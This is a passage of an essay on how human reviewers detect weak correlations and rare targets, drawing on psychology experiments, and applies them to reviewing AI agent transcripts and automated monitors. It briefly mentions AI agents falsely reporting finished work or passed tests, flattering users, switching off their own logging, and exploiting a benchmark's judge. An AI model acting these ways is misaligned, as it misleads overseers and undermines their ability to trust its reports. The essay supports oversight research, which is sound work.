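People can keep only a handful of cases in mind at once. The psychologist Yaakov Kareev argued in *Through a narrow window* (1995) that this limit may sometimes help them detect correlations. When two variables are correlated, the correlations in small samples have a skewed distribution, and more than half of the samples show a stronger correlation than the true one. The skew is greater in smaller samples. The limit on working memory might therefore make correlations look stronger and stop people from missing strong relationships.

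The skew itself is modest. For two normally distributed variables with a true correlation of 0.5, about 54% of samples of seven pairs show a correlation above 0.5. A larger effect comes from the fact that small samples vary so much. Suppose someone notices a relationship only if the correlation in the cases they remember exceeds 0.65, and compare a person who remembers seven pairs with one who remembers 28:

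| True correlation | Pairs remembered | Correlation needed to notice | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 0.65 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 28 | 0.65 | 1% |
| 0 | 7 | 0.65 | 6% |
| 0 | 28 | 0.65 | less than 0.01% |

The person with the smaller memory is much more likely to notice the real correlation, but also raises a false alarm 6% of the time. The smaller sample helps only because the criterion is set far above the true correlation. With a better criterion, more data improves sensitivity. If the person who remembers 28 pairs lowered their criterion to 0.3, they would also raise false alarms about 6% of the time, but would detect the real correlation 51% of the time, compared with 18% for the person with the smaller memory.

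In *The effect of working memory capacity limitations on the intuitive assessment*, Cahan and Mor also challenge the idea that limited memory has a consistent effect. If people mostly remember the earliest cases, as Kareev's theory assumes, the effect varies considerably between individuals and can weaken a perceived correlation as well as strengthen it. Reviewers who saw different early cases might then form different impressions of the same model.

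Kareev's argument fits rare misbehaviour poorly in any case. At a base rate of 2%, about 87% of random sets of seven transcripts contain no false claim, so there is no correlation for memory to amplify. If a set contains one transcript with both a deadline and a false claim, and six with neither, phi is exactly 1 and the pattern may look striking. This would happen in about 1.7% of sets from the invented transcripts, but also in about 0.65% of sets if deadlines made no difference. Seeing such a set would give a reviewer a reason to investigate, but not much more.

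### When joint presence deserves the most weight

McKenzie and Mikkelsen argue that giving joint presence the most weight can be rational. On their view, people who look at a set of cases are trying to work out whether a relationship exists in the wider world, not to summarise the set, and some cases are better evidence of such a relationship than others.

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if there is a relationship than if there isn't. Suppose two events each occur in 10% of cases, and the correlation between them is either 0.5 or zero. If they are unrelated, both will occur in 1% of cases and neither will occur in 81%. If the correlation is 0.5, these figures become 5.5% and 85.5%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5.5 for a case where both events occur and only 1.06 for a case where neither does. A case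 where only one event occurs has a ratio of 0.5, so it counts as evidence against a relationship.

This is because, with the base rates held fixed, a positive correlation adds the same amount to the probabilities of joint presence and joint absence, which is a larger proportional increase for whichever was smaller. If the events have base rates p and q and are unrelated, joint presence has probability pq and joint absence has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The first is smaller whenever p + q is less than 1. In the treatment example the base rates sum to well over 1, which is why joint presence is a poor guide there.

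To test whether people adjust to rarity, McKenzie and Mikkelsen showed 160 students profiles of people who might have a certain genotype and personality trait. For half the students, both features were rare (10%), and for the other half, both were common (90%). The students then chose whether a person with both features or a person with neither was stronger evidence of a relationship. The share choosing the person with neither rose from 16% when the features were rare to 39% when they were common. This shift was in the right direction, but most students still chose the person with both, even when the features were common.

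The effect was stronger with familiar subjects. In a second experiment, students looked for a relationship between emotional problems and dropping out of high school, both of which they knew were rare. They generally chose the emotionally disturbed student who had dropped out as the best evidence. Most still chose that student when the records listed "no" for emotionally healthy and "no" for graduated, so that both traits were absent. People can therefore give weight to absence when they understand that it is rare.

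Rare misbehaviour easily meets McKenzie and Mikkelsen's condition. If false claims occur in 2% of transcripts, joint presence is more informative than joint absence for any prompt feature found in fewer than 98% of transcripts. For deadlines, the figures are:

| Transcript | Share if linked | Share if not linked | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline, false claim | 1.0% | 0.4% | 2.5 |
| Deadline, no false claim | 19.0% | 19.6% | 0.97 |
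| No deadline, false claim | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.63 |
| No deadline, no false claim | 79.0% | 78.4% | 1.01 |

People usually rank the top and bottom of this list correctly, but they probably get the middle wrong. They tend to give cases where only the first event occurs at least as much weight as cases where only the second does, but here a false claim without a deadline is far more informative than a deadline without a false claim.

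The 20 bad transcripts contain nearly all the evidence. Their likelihood ratios multiply to about 87 to 1 in favour of a link, while those of the 980 clean transcripts multiply to only 1.1 to 1. But this calculation assumes that the reviewer already knows what share of all prompts mention a deadline. A text search can count those prompts, so reviewers don't need to read the clean transcripts to get that figure.

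McKenzie and Mikkelsen therefore justify paying close attention to cases where both features are present, but not judging by the number of those cases alone. Their condition can fail in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In gersonkroiz's attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's experiment, 85% of the code was vulnerable even without a trigger. If half of the prompts in such a test contained a trigger, the strongest evidence for a link would come from secure answers to prompts without one.

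### People predict better than they rate

Some later work found better human judgement. Well and colleagues asked half of their students to predict scores as well as rate the strength of the correlation. After seeing 30 pairs for a company, these students saw 30 more commuting distances one at a time, and guessed each efficiency score before seeing the true one. Their ratings of strength were not much better than those of the students who made no predictions, but their predictions were good. For the correlation of 0.6, the ideal prediction rises by 0.6 points for each extra unit of distance, and theirs rose by 0.65 on average. For the correlation of 0.9, theirs rose by 0.81. All 20 students predicted more accurately as the correlation increased.

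The students may have found the rating scale confusing. Many seemed uncomfortable expressing the strength of a relationship as a number, and they used very different parts of the scale. *Subject sensitivity to changes in task and stimulus characteristics* (Stone, 1989) found that ratings also depend on how the instructions explain strength. Students told to think about prediction errors gave more weight to scatter in the data than students given other instructions did. Low ratings therefore don't prove that people have learned nothing from the data.

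However, prediction did not help with the weakest correlation, 0.1. The students' predictions had a correlation of −0.04 with the true scores, which is no better than guessing. Students who started with the correlation of 0.9 also kept relying on distance when it had become almost useless, while those who started with 0.1 did not. A reviewer who has just investigated a strong pattern might likewise expect another in the next batch.

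Other favourable results also involve strong relationships. *The Effects of Observation and Intervention*, a US Army study (Kelley and Athy, 2009), found that people's judgements followed the correlations in the data they observed. In the positive cases, the two conditional rates differed by 50 percentage points, about 13 times the gap in the invented transcripts. In experiments Mata describes, people accurately judged how much control they had over an outcome when they had some, but often thought they had control when they had none. They more often recognised that there was no relationship when the experimenter made clear that this was possible. Reviewers asked about a suspected pattern should probably also be told that it may not exist.

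### Noticing a relationship nobody has mentioned

In all of these experiments, the researchers told people which two things to compare. Smedslund's cards had five symptoms and five diagnoses, or 25 possible pairs, and the instructions specified one pair. Mata, following an earlier review by the psychologist Jennifer Crocker, divides judging covariation into five steps: deciding what data to collect, sampling cases, interpreting them, remembering them and combining them. The researchers had usually done the first two steps and made the third trivial, whereas a reviewer of transcripts has to do all five.

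This makes the results more of an upper limit than an estimate of what reviewers would achieve. If people who are looking at the right two columns can barely see a correlation of 0.4, they are unlikely to notice one of 0.1 among dozens of features while reading for something else. There may be exceptions, because one memorable transcript can give a reviewer an idea they would never have got from a table of counts. Someone can then test that idea by counting.

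The value of such a hunch depends on how hard it would be to test every pair instead. Suppose a company labels its transcripts for 40 prompt features and ten kinds of misbehaviour, giving 400 pairs to test. Testing the deadline question alone takes about 330 transcripts per group. With a Bonferroni correction, it would take about 570 if the question were one of ten hunches, and about 930 if it were one of all 400 pairs. Good hunches would therefore reduce the number of transcripts needed by less than two thirds, which matters if people have to read them but much less if a program can label them.

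## Drawings and photographs: how expectation shapes the patterns people report

People in the experiments with bare numbers had no particular reason to expect one pattern over another. Reviewers of AI transcripts usually do, because they have read about models that flatter users, deceive them or report work they never did, and they have ideas about which prompts lead to this behaviour. Psychologists have used drawings, handwriting samples and photographs to study how such expectations affect judgements of covariation. Only the study of photographs concerned AI, and it used training data rather than transcripts.

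### Signs in patients' drawings

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws people and a clinical psychologist looks for signs of the patient's personality and troubles in the drawings. By the 1960s, many studies had shown that popular signs did not indicate what clinicians thought they did, but clinicians still believed in them. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes how, in 1967, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman investigated why. They first asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms. The clinicians largely agreed with one another. For example, 91% said that unusual eyes indicated suspiciousness, and 82% said that a large or emphasised head indicated intelligence.

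The Chapmans then gave students a set of drawings. Each came with two statements about the person who drew it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans spread six such symptoms evenly over the drawings, so that no symptom was correlated with any feature. Afterwards they asked the students which features had tended to appear with which symptoms, and the students named the same pairs as the clinicians.

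The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation. Their definition covers reporting a correlation that doesn't exist, reporting one as stronger than it is, and reporting one in the wrong direction.

King and Koehler (2000) report in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference* that students in the first experiment saw each drawing for 30 seconds. The illusion was just as strong both when students went through the drawings once a day for three days and when they could study each drawing for as long as they liked.

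In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the experiment with the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. Most clinicians thought that certain answers, such as feminine clothing, were signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then treated as a diagnosis. Students reported the same signs from records in which those answers had no correlation with homosexuality. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982) suggests that clinicians may project their own preconceptions onto patients, much as patients supposedly project their personalities onto the inkblots.

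Training may even strengthen the illusion. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which Dowling and Graham paired the names of a personality questionnaire's scales with ten descriptions of behaviour, again with no real relation between them. Undergraduates reported a link for six of the ten descriptions, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported one for nine.

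One weakness of the Chapmans' method is that they asked students to name the features that had gone with each symptom. This implied that there were some, so a student who had noticed none might have offered a sensible guess.

### Handwriting that contradicts the expectation

King and Koehler addressed this problem in two experiments on graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. They gave 78 students a casebook with 40 handwriting samples, each next to an invented personality profile. The students had 15 minutes to look for connections, and could turn back to earlier pages. They then rated 84 possible links on a scale from −4 to 4, where zero meant no link. King and Koehler warned them that some or all of the handwriting features might predict nothing.

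Half of the students had a casebook with every personality score reversed, so any accidental link in one version ran the opposite way in the other. If the students had relied on the cases, the two groups should have given opposite or unrelated ratings, but their average ratings correlated at 0.83. The ratings followed the meanings of the words. A separate group of 80 students, who did not know that handwriting was involved, had rated how similar words such as "fast" and "impulsive" were in meaning. These similarities accounted for 47% of the variation in the average ratings.

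In the second experiment, King and Koehler gave 58 other students casebooks with four nearly perfect correlations, of 0.95 or more. In one version of the casebook, two correlations ran in the direction graphologists claim and two ran against it. The other version reversed all four. The table shows average ratings from both experiments. A positive number means students saw the link graphologists claim, and a negative number means they saw its opposite.

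| Supposed link | Real correlation as claimed | No real correlation | Real correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large writing and egotism | 1.93 | 1.30 | −0.50 |
| Expansive writing and extroversion | 1.90 | 0.85 | −0.12 |
| Rising lines and optimism | 1.04 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Fast writing and impulsiveness | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.57 |

If the students had used only the casebook, the last column would be the reverse of the first. For writing speed, they reported the claimed link almost as strongly when the cases showed the opposite. King and Koehler say students could generally identify the direction of a reversed correlation, except for speed. That seems overstated, since only the rating for size clearly has the correct sign. For spacing and slope, expectation and evidence roughly cancelled out on average, though some students may have followed the cases and others the words.

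King and Koehler offer two reasons why speed was different. "Fast" and "impulsive" were closer in meaning than any other pair they tested, and speed was among the hardest features to judge from the page. People can more easily read an ambiguous case as confirming what they expect. Expectations can also affect which links people consider, how much weight they give to confirming cases, and which cases they remember.

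The warning that there might be no links did not prevent any of this. Telling reviewers that a suspected pattern may not exist is still sensible, but it probably won't be enough by itself.

King and Koehler cite a review of more than 200 studies that put the real correlation between handwriting and personality at 0.12, which may be an overestimate. They think this is far too weak for anyone to see, so belief in graphology must have another source. The link between deadlines and false claims in the invented transcripts is about as weak (phi = 0.11), as is CrowdStrike's result for Tibet (phi = 0.10). A reviewer who correctly reports a link of that size may well do so because they expected it rather than because they saw it.

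### How strong expectations meet strong data

In 1984 the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Naomi Tabachnik proposed a general account of such results. They argued that a judgement of covariation depends on both the person's expectation and the information in front of them, and that the relative strength of the two decides the outcome:

| | Weak data | Strong data |
|---|---|---|
| Weak expectation | People make no judgement, or make one with little confidence | People follow the data |
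| Strong expectation | People follow the expectation | If the two agree, people are accurate and confident; if they conflict, the expectation usually wins |

*Effects of Expectancy on Assessing Covariation in Data* (Billman, Bornstein and Richards, 1992) summarises the implication: people are sensitive to real correlations only when they have no relevant belief or when their belief matches the data. King and Koehler's results roughly fit this. Ratings followed the expectation when the cases showed no correlation, but when strong data conflicted with the expectation, it completely overrode the data only for writing speed.

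Weak signals are weak data by definition. On this account, a reviewer who looks for one will either have no firm opinion or report what they already believed, in which case they will be right only if that belief was right.

Billman and colleagues tested the effect of expecting two variables to be unrelated. They showed 48 students data sets on pairs of familiar variables. Each set had 15 observations, presented together on the page, and a correlation of 0.5, zero or −0.5. Students who expected a positive or negative relation gave ratings biased in that direction, but still rated the different correlations differently. Students with no opinion did best, and those who believed the variables were unrelated could barely tell the correlations apart.

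In terms of signal detection, expecting a link mainly affected the students' readiness to report one, while expecting no link left their ratings almost useless. This could explain how experts overlook signs that work. The title of the Chapmans' 1969 paper calls illusory correlation "an obstacle to the use of valid psychodiagnostic signs", and a valid sign that looks irrelevant is much like Billman's unrelated variables. Someone convinced that an agent's writing style has nothing to do with its honesty might see a correlation of 0.5 between them and rate it no higher than a correlation of zero.

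### Happy white faces and unhappy Black faces

Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar studied a pattern that should have been far easier to see. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), 769 people across three online experiments examined a prototype AI system for recognising emotions from faces, along with photographs from its training data. In one version, every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black, so race and emotion were perfectly correlated (phi = 1).

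Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the designs. The first experiment tested uneven pairings of race and emotion, and the second tested data that left out a racial group, for example by showing only white faces. The third recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and had five conditions:

- happy white faces and unhappy Black faces
- happy Black faces and unhappy white faces
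- only white faces
- only Black faces
- no relation between race and emotion

In each experiment, the researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Most reported no bias. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to report bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

This question can't show whether people failed to see the pattern. To report bias, a participant had to notice that race and emotion went together, realise that a system trained on these photographs might misread other faces, and regard that as unequal treatment. Someone could fail at any of these steps, and Sundar's explanations point to different ones. Penn State quotes him as saying people failed to recognise that race and emotion were linked. But Rogers reports in *PSU study* that Sundar also said the photographs didn't bother participants,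 who assumed the system was only meant to sort happy faces from sad ones. He attributes this to a belief that machines are objective.

The results for Black participants suggest that failing to see the pattern is only part of the explanation. Pairing happy Black faces with unhappy white faces creates as strong a correlation as the reverse, but Black participants reacted mainly to the version that portrayed their own group badly. Whether they reported a problem depended on who stood to be harmed as well as on how strongly race and emotion were correlated.

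To separate the possibilities, the researchers could ask participants what share of the happy faces were white, or have them guess the race of the next happy face before it appears. Someone who guesses correctly but still reports no bias has picked up the pattern and doesn't consider it a problem. In earlier experiments, people's predictions showed knowledge of correlations that their ratings didn't, so the gap between participants' guesses and their reports of bias could be large.

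People noticed bias more readily when the system performed badly, for example when it misclassified Black people's expressions but classified white people's correctly. Sundar told Rogers that even then, many dismissed it as a one-time failure. Transcript reviewers who report each false claim as a separate bug make a similar mistake.

### Rare behaviour in small groups

The expectations in these experiments came from outside the data, but David Hamilton and Robert Gifford showed in 1976 that people can also report a nonexistent correlation between things they have no prior opinion about. *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020) gives the figures. Participants read statements about members of two groups, called only A and B, with more statements about A. In both groups, 69% of the behaviour was desirable, but participants estimated 66% for A and 56%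 for B, so they thought worse of the smaller group.

Hamilton and Gifford argued that rare things attract attention. Bad behaviour and members of group B were both rare, so people would find the combination especially memorable and overestimate how often it happened. Early studies seemed to confirm this, because people recalled such cases more often. But people who already think badly of B will also guess "B" when they can't remember who did something bad. Later experiments separated memory from guessing and found that people didn't remember the rare combination any better.

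Some explanations don't assume any special bias towards rare events. One is that people sensibly make cautious estimates when they have little information. The rule of succession, a standard formula for this, adds one imaginary good case and one imaginary bad case to each count. Suppose participants read 26 statements about A, 18 of them desirable, and 13 about B, 9 of them desirable. The rule gives 68% for A and 67% for B, a difference in the right direction but of only one percentage point instead of ten. Adding more imaginary cases can widen the difference, but if half of them are good and there are twice as many real statements about A as about B, it never exceeds about three points, so caution alone can't explain the whole effect.

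Bott favours a different account, in which people rely on totals. They know that most statements are about A and that most behaviour is good, and infer that the two common things go together, as do the two rare ones. This inference, called a pseudocontingency, can occur when people see only the totals, and even when the rare combination never appears. For example, if there are 24 statements about A, half of them desirable, and 12 about B, all desirable, B is clearly the better group, but someone relying on the totals (24 about A, 24 desirable) would still infer that A is better. People have drawn this wrong conclusion from data of this kind. Bott argues that the inference isn't illogical, because using the rules of probability to update beliefs about the combinations from the totals leads to the same conclusion.

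Misbehaviour is nearly always rare, so transcript reviewers who reasoned from totals would associate it with whatever else was rare, such as a small customer group or an unusual language. In the invented example, a fifth of prompts mention a deadline, so these reviewers would blame deadlines for false claims whether or not there was a link. If four fifths of prompts mentioned a deadline, they would blame the lack of one. Bott found that people made far fewer such errors when they searched for information themselves. It might therefore help to let reviewers request transcripts from each group instead of reading whatever comes next in a queue.

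### Two predictions for transcript review

These experiments suggest that reviewers will over-report kinds of misbehaviour they have read about and miss kinds that nobody has named. Both are predictions, because the experiments used drawings, handwriting, photographs and short statements rather than examples of AI behaviour.

Over-reporting is most likely where a link sounds natural. Reviewers might report a link between deadlines and false claims of finished work from almost any batch of transcripts, because the two seem related, as wide eyes and suspicion do. Mata notes that people tend to interpret new cases using categories they have used recently, so a reviewer who spends the morning on flattery may find more of it in the afternoon. Fear may have a similar effect. In an experiment that Watts and colleagues describe, women with a strong fear of snakes or spiders overestimated how often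 electric shocks followed pictures of these animals, although shocks followed pictures of flowers and mushrooms just as often.

Reviewers may miss an unnamed kind of misbehaviour because they believe the relevant features are unrelated, like the students who could not tell Billman's correlations apart, or because they have never thought about those features. Having no opinion helped in Billman's experiment, but only because the experimenters told the students which two variables to compare. AI judges may have a similar weakness. One missed an exploit in the coding benchmark Commit0 that the judge's instructions had not named.

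Both predictions apply mainly to weak signals. Unlike an ambiguous drawing of a face, a log can show conclusively that an agent never ran its tests. Reviewers who came across an agent deleting a customer's database would notice the problem even if nobody had named it. Expectations should matter more for vague judgements, such as whether an answer is too flattering, and for spotting links across many transcripts.

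An experimenter could test the predictions by adding a second possible link to the batches of 1,000 transcripts described earlier. It should be one that nobody would expect, such as a link between false claims and prompts that contain a table. Suppose reviewers report the deadline link in 80% of the batches that contain it and 70% of those that don't, and the table link in 15% and 10%. D-prime would be about 0.3 for deadlines and 0.2 for tables, so reviewers would be poor at detecting both links and only slightly better with deadlines, despite their 80% hit rate.

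King and Koehler's procedure suggests a remedy for over-reporting. To measure the correlations in their casebooks, they had ten people rate the handwriting by itself, then calculated how the average ratings correlated with the personality scores. The raters agreed closely, even about speed. A company could similarly have one person judge whether an agent's claim is false without seeing the user's prompt, use a text search to find the deadlines, and have a program fill in the contingency table. The reviewer's beliefs about deadlines would then be unlikely to affect the count.

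## Rare targets in baggage, mammograms and flagged transcripts

Reviewers have expectations about how often misbehaviour occurs, as well as where. Someone who has just read 200 harmless transcripts will reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too. Psychologists have studied this expectation in people who search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag or a tumour in a mammogram. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This effect matters for misbehaviour that a careful reader could find in a single transcript. However, nearly all the experiments below used images, and none used AI transcripts.

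### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). They could look at each image for as long as they wanted, so they didn't miss the tools for lack of time.

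Researchers usually give two explanations for why people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The first is that people who expect few targets adopt a stricter criterion and want more evidence before they call an ambiguous object a target, so they look at a target and reject it. The second is that they stop searching sooner because they rarely gain anything by continuing, so they may never look at the target.

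An eye tracker can show whether a searcher missed a target without ever looking at it or looked at it and failed to report it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 32 students search displays of 24 letters for a T or an O. Each of these two targets appeared in 10% of displays. The students missed 32% of the targets, and in more than half of those cases they had never looked at the target. Patience also seems to help. Among the 141 students in Peltier and Becker (2017), *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, those who spent longer on displays without a target tended to be more accurate when targets were rare, with a correlation of 0.79.

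*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity hardly changed. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be smaller, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had enough data to include. The measured criterion also doesn't fully separate reluctance to report a target from stopping the search early, because both lead people to report fewer targets.

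A stricter criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. If every error matters equally, and a share p of cases contain the target, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Ana, the invented reviewer with a d-prime of 2.1, makes 102 errors in 1,000 transcripts, 98 of them false alarms. Her criterion is 0.2, but the formula gives 1.8 as the criterion that would minimise her errors. With that criterion, she would make about 18 errors, wrongly reporting only about two clean transcripts but missing about 16 of the 20 false claims.

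The two kinds of error rarely matter equally. Ana's actual criterion is the best one if missing a false claim is about 30 times as bad as reporting a clean transcript. A company that wants reviewers to tolerate many false alarms must therefore ask them to override a habit that serves people well elsewhere. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) likewise argues that it is usually wise to doubt that you have seen something very rare, but not when you are a doctor screening for cancer.

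### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans and her colleagues tested whether experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a city hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

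The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six readers in the laboratory found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in the clinic, so those seven weren't too faint to see. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance. The pooled rates give a d-prime of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so in the clinic the radiologists may have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases, as well as less willing to call a case cancer. With only 50 cancers, the difference in d-prime could also be due to chance.

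The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for real patients than for an experiment. But people who know they are being tested may also read more carefully than usual. A cleaner comparison would be very hard to run, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, suggests that low prevalence may cause about half of the misses in breast screening.

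Newly trained airport screeners also show the effect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which they searched several sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners did better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the next one, where banned objects were rare again.

Targets can also be far rarer than the 1% or 2% typical of laboratory work. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of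 the time. Part of the gap may be because players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

Mitroff concluded that the players were responding to how often each item appeared. If transcript reviewers respond the same way, a reviewer who finds a false test report every day could still overlook an agent that switches off its own logging, because agents almost never do that.

### When people widen their definition instead

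In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and colleagues reported the opposite effect, in which people widen their definition of a thing as it becomes rarer. They called this prevalence-induced concept change. They showed people dots one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces among harmless ones, and for unethical studies among research proposals.

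In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues traced the difference to whether people learn if their answers are right. They repeated the experiment with dots and analysed the answers of 51 people. Half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only 10% of the next 400 were. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. As blue dots became rare, people grew stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and more lenient when they didn't. Their sensitivity barely changed in either case.

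Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to behave consistently, but that feedback changes the information they act on. Without feedback, they notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, and compensate. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and become more cautious. This caution can outlast the feedback. In a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had received feedback first did not widen their definition when it stopped.

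In visual search, feedback changes the size of the effect but doesn't reverse it. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards a stricter criterion was about one standard deviation larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in those that gave none. Some search-like tasks show no shift without feedback, including one in which people watched for road hazards. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate how many targets people miss at work.

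Nearly all the errors that transcript reviewers hear about are probably false alarms. If they report a harmless transcript, someone investigates and tells them so, but they may never find out about a bad one they passed over. In Lyu's account, this kind of feedback makes people stricter about what they report.

### Remedies and their cost in false alarms

Many attempts to remove the effect have failed. Showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at did not help, and neither did splitting the display in half or making people wait before answering. One group of researchers eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, but this meant that people picked an item in every display, including those with no target. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was actually a target, the effect came back.

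The table below compares the remedies that have had some success. Kunar and colleagues report their results mainly as standardised differences, which measure the gap between two groups in units of the typical spread between people. By convention, a value of 0.8 or more is considered large.

| Remedy | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of frequent targets, with feedback | No higher than at 50% prevalence | Rose | About the same |
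| Probe trials spread through the task (Becker and colleagues) | Fell from 32% to 24% | No significant change | Possibly higher |
| False feedback about misses (Kunar and colleagues) | Fell (1.6) | Rose (1.3) | No significant change |
| False feedback about both kinds of error (Kunar and colleagues) | No significant change | Rose (1.0) | No significant change |
| A text on the medical importance of the task (Kunar and colleagues) | Fell (0.9) | No significant change | No significant change |
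| Catch trials in place of a second reader (Chen and Howe) | Probably fell | Nearly tripled, to about 20% | About the same |

The first remedy, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), dates from 2007. Wolfe and colleagues gave people 1,000 images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. At intervals they inserted ten blocks of 40 images, with targets in half the images, and gave feedback only on those blocks. The blocks made people readier to report a target, and they stayed that way when targets were rare, so they missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms. The remedy added 400 images to every 1,000, and its benefit fades within a few dozen images. Later studies of airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that such blocks also improved sensitivity.

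Becker's probe trials are single displays, scattered through the task, that always contain a target. Airports use a similar system that projects pictures of weapons into images of travellers' bags and tells the screener afterwards. Probes helped people in Becker's experiments find more of the real targets, but only if the probes resembled those targets. When every probe was a T, people got no better at finding an O, because, as eye tracking showed, probes drew their gaze towards items that shared the probe's shape. Feedback on the probes wasn't essential, so they probably helped mainly by making targets seem more common. Targets were in fact more common, since the probes doubled the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40% in the eye-tracking experiment.

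False alarms stayed at about 2% or less in most of these experiments, because people rarely mistake an L for a T. A looser criterion would therefore have added very few false alarms. Chen and Howe's experiments suggest what happens when harmless cases look suspicious. They compared two ways to use the same amount of work. In one, two students read every display and a third settled disagreements, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one student read each display and used the time saved to read extra displays that always contained a target, which raised the share of displays with targets from 4% to 44%.

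When the target was a letter, hits probably rose more than false alarms did. When it was a blurred disc, meant to resemble a tumour, hits probably also rose, but false alarms nearly tripled. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their study was small, with 14 first readers in each experiment, none of them radiologists. Still, misbehaviour in transcripts is often more like the disc than the letter.

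Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's motivation. Volunteers with no medical training searched 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained a cancer. After each block, some read false feedback saying that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%. This made them more willing to report a cancer, whether or not one was there. Feedback that also falsely criticised their false alarms worked less well, because volunteers still raised more false alarms than a group without feedback but no longer missed significantly fewer cancers.

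People who read a short text about the dangers of misdiagnosis missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral text, with almost no difference in false alarms. But each group had only 20 people, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A signed promise to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms, perhaps because people already took the mammograms seriously. Money may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones.

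A second reader helps less if both readers tend to miss the same targets. Suppose each reader misses 30% of targets and wrongly reports 20% of clean cases, as the radiologists did in the clinic. If their errors are independent and a case is flagged when either reader reports it, the pair misses only 9% of targets but wrongly flags 36% of clean cases. If a third reader with the same independent error rates settles disagreements, the team misses 22% and wrongly flags 10%, both lower than for one reader. Research is divided on whether a second reader helps in practice. Chen and Howe cite the 2007 experiments as evidence that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too, while Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which a second reader did reduce the effect.

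Another approach is to choose better searchers. Peltier and Becker found that five quick measures, including visual memory and the ability to stay alert, together accounted for more than half of the differences in people's accuracy with rare targets. The best single predictor was accuracy when half of the displays contained a target. A company could therefore compare potential reviewers using a short test with many bad transcripts, instead of waiting months for enough real ones. The scores could be used to predict who is likely to do better, but they would overstate reviewers' accuracy when bad transcripts are rare.

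### One bad transcript in 100,000

Automated monitors should reduce the problem, since misbehaviour is much more common among the transcripts they flag for people to read. How much more common depends on how often the monitor flags clean transcripts. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 contains a certain kind of misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be real, though someone who heard only the 90% and 0.1% figures might expect most of them to be.

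It is easier to see what happens by imagining 10 million transcripts and counting:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No misbehaviour | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

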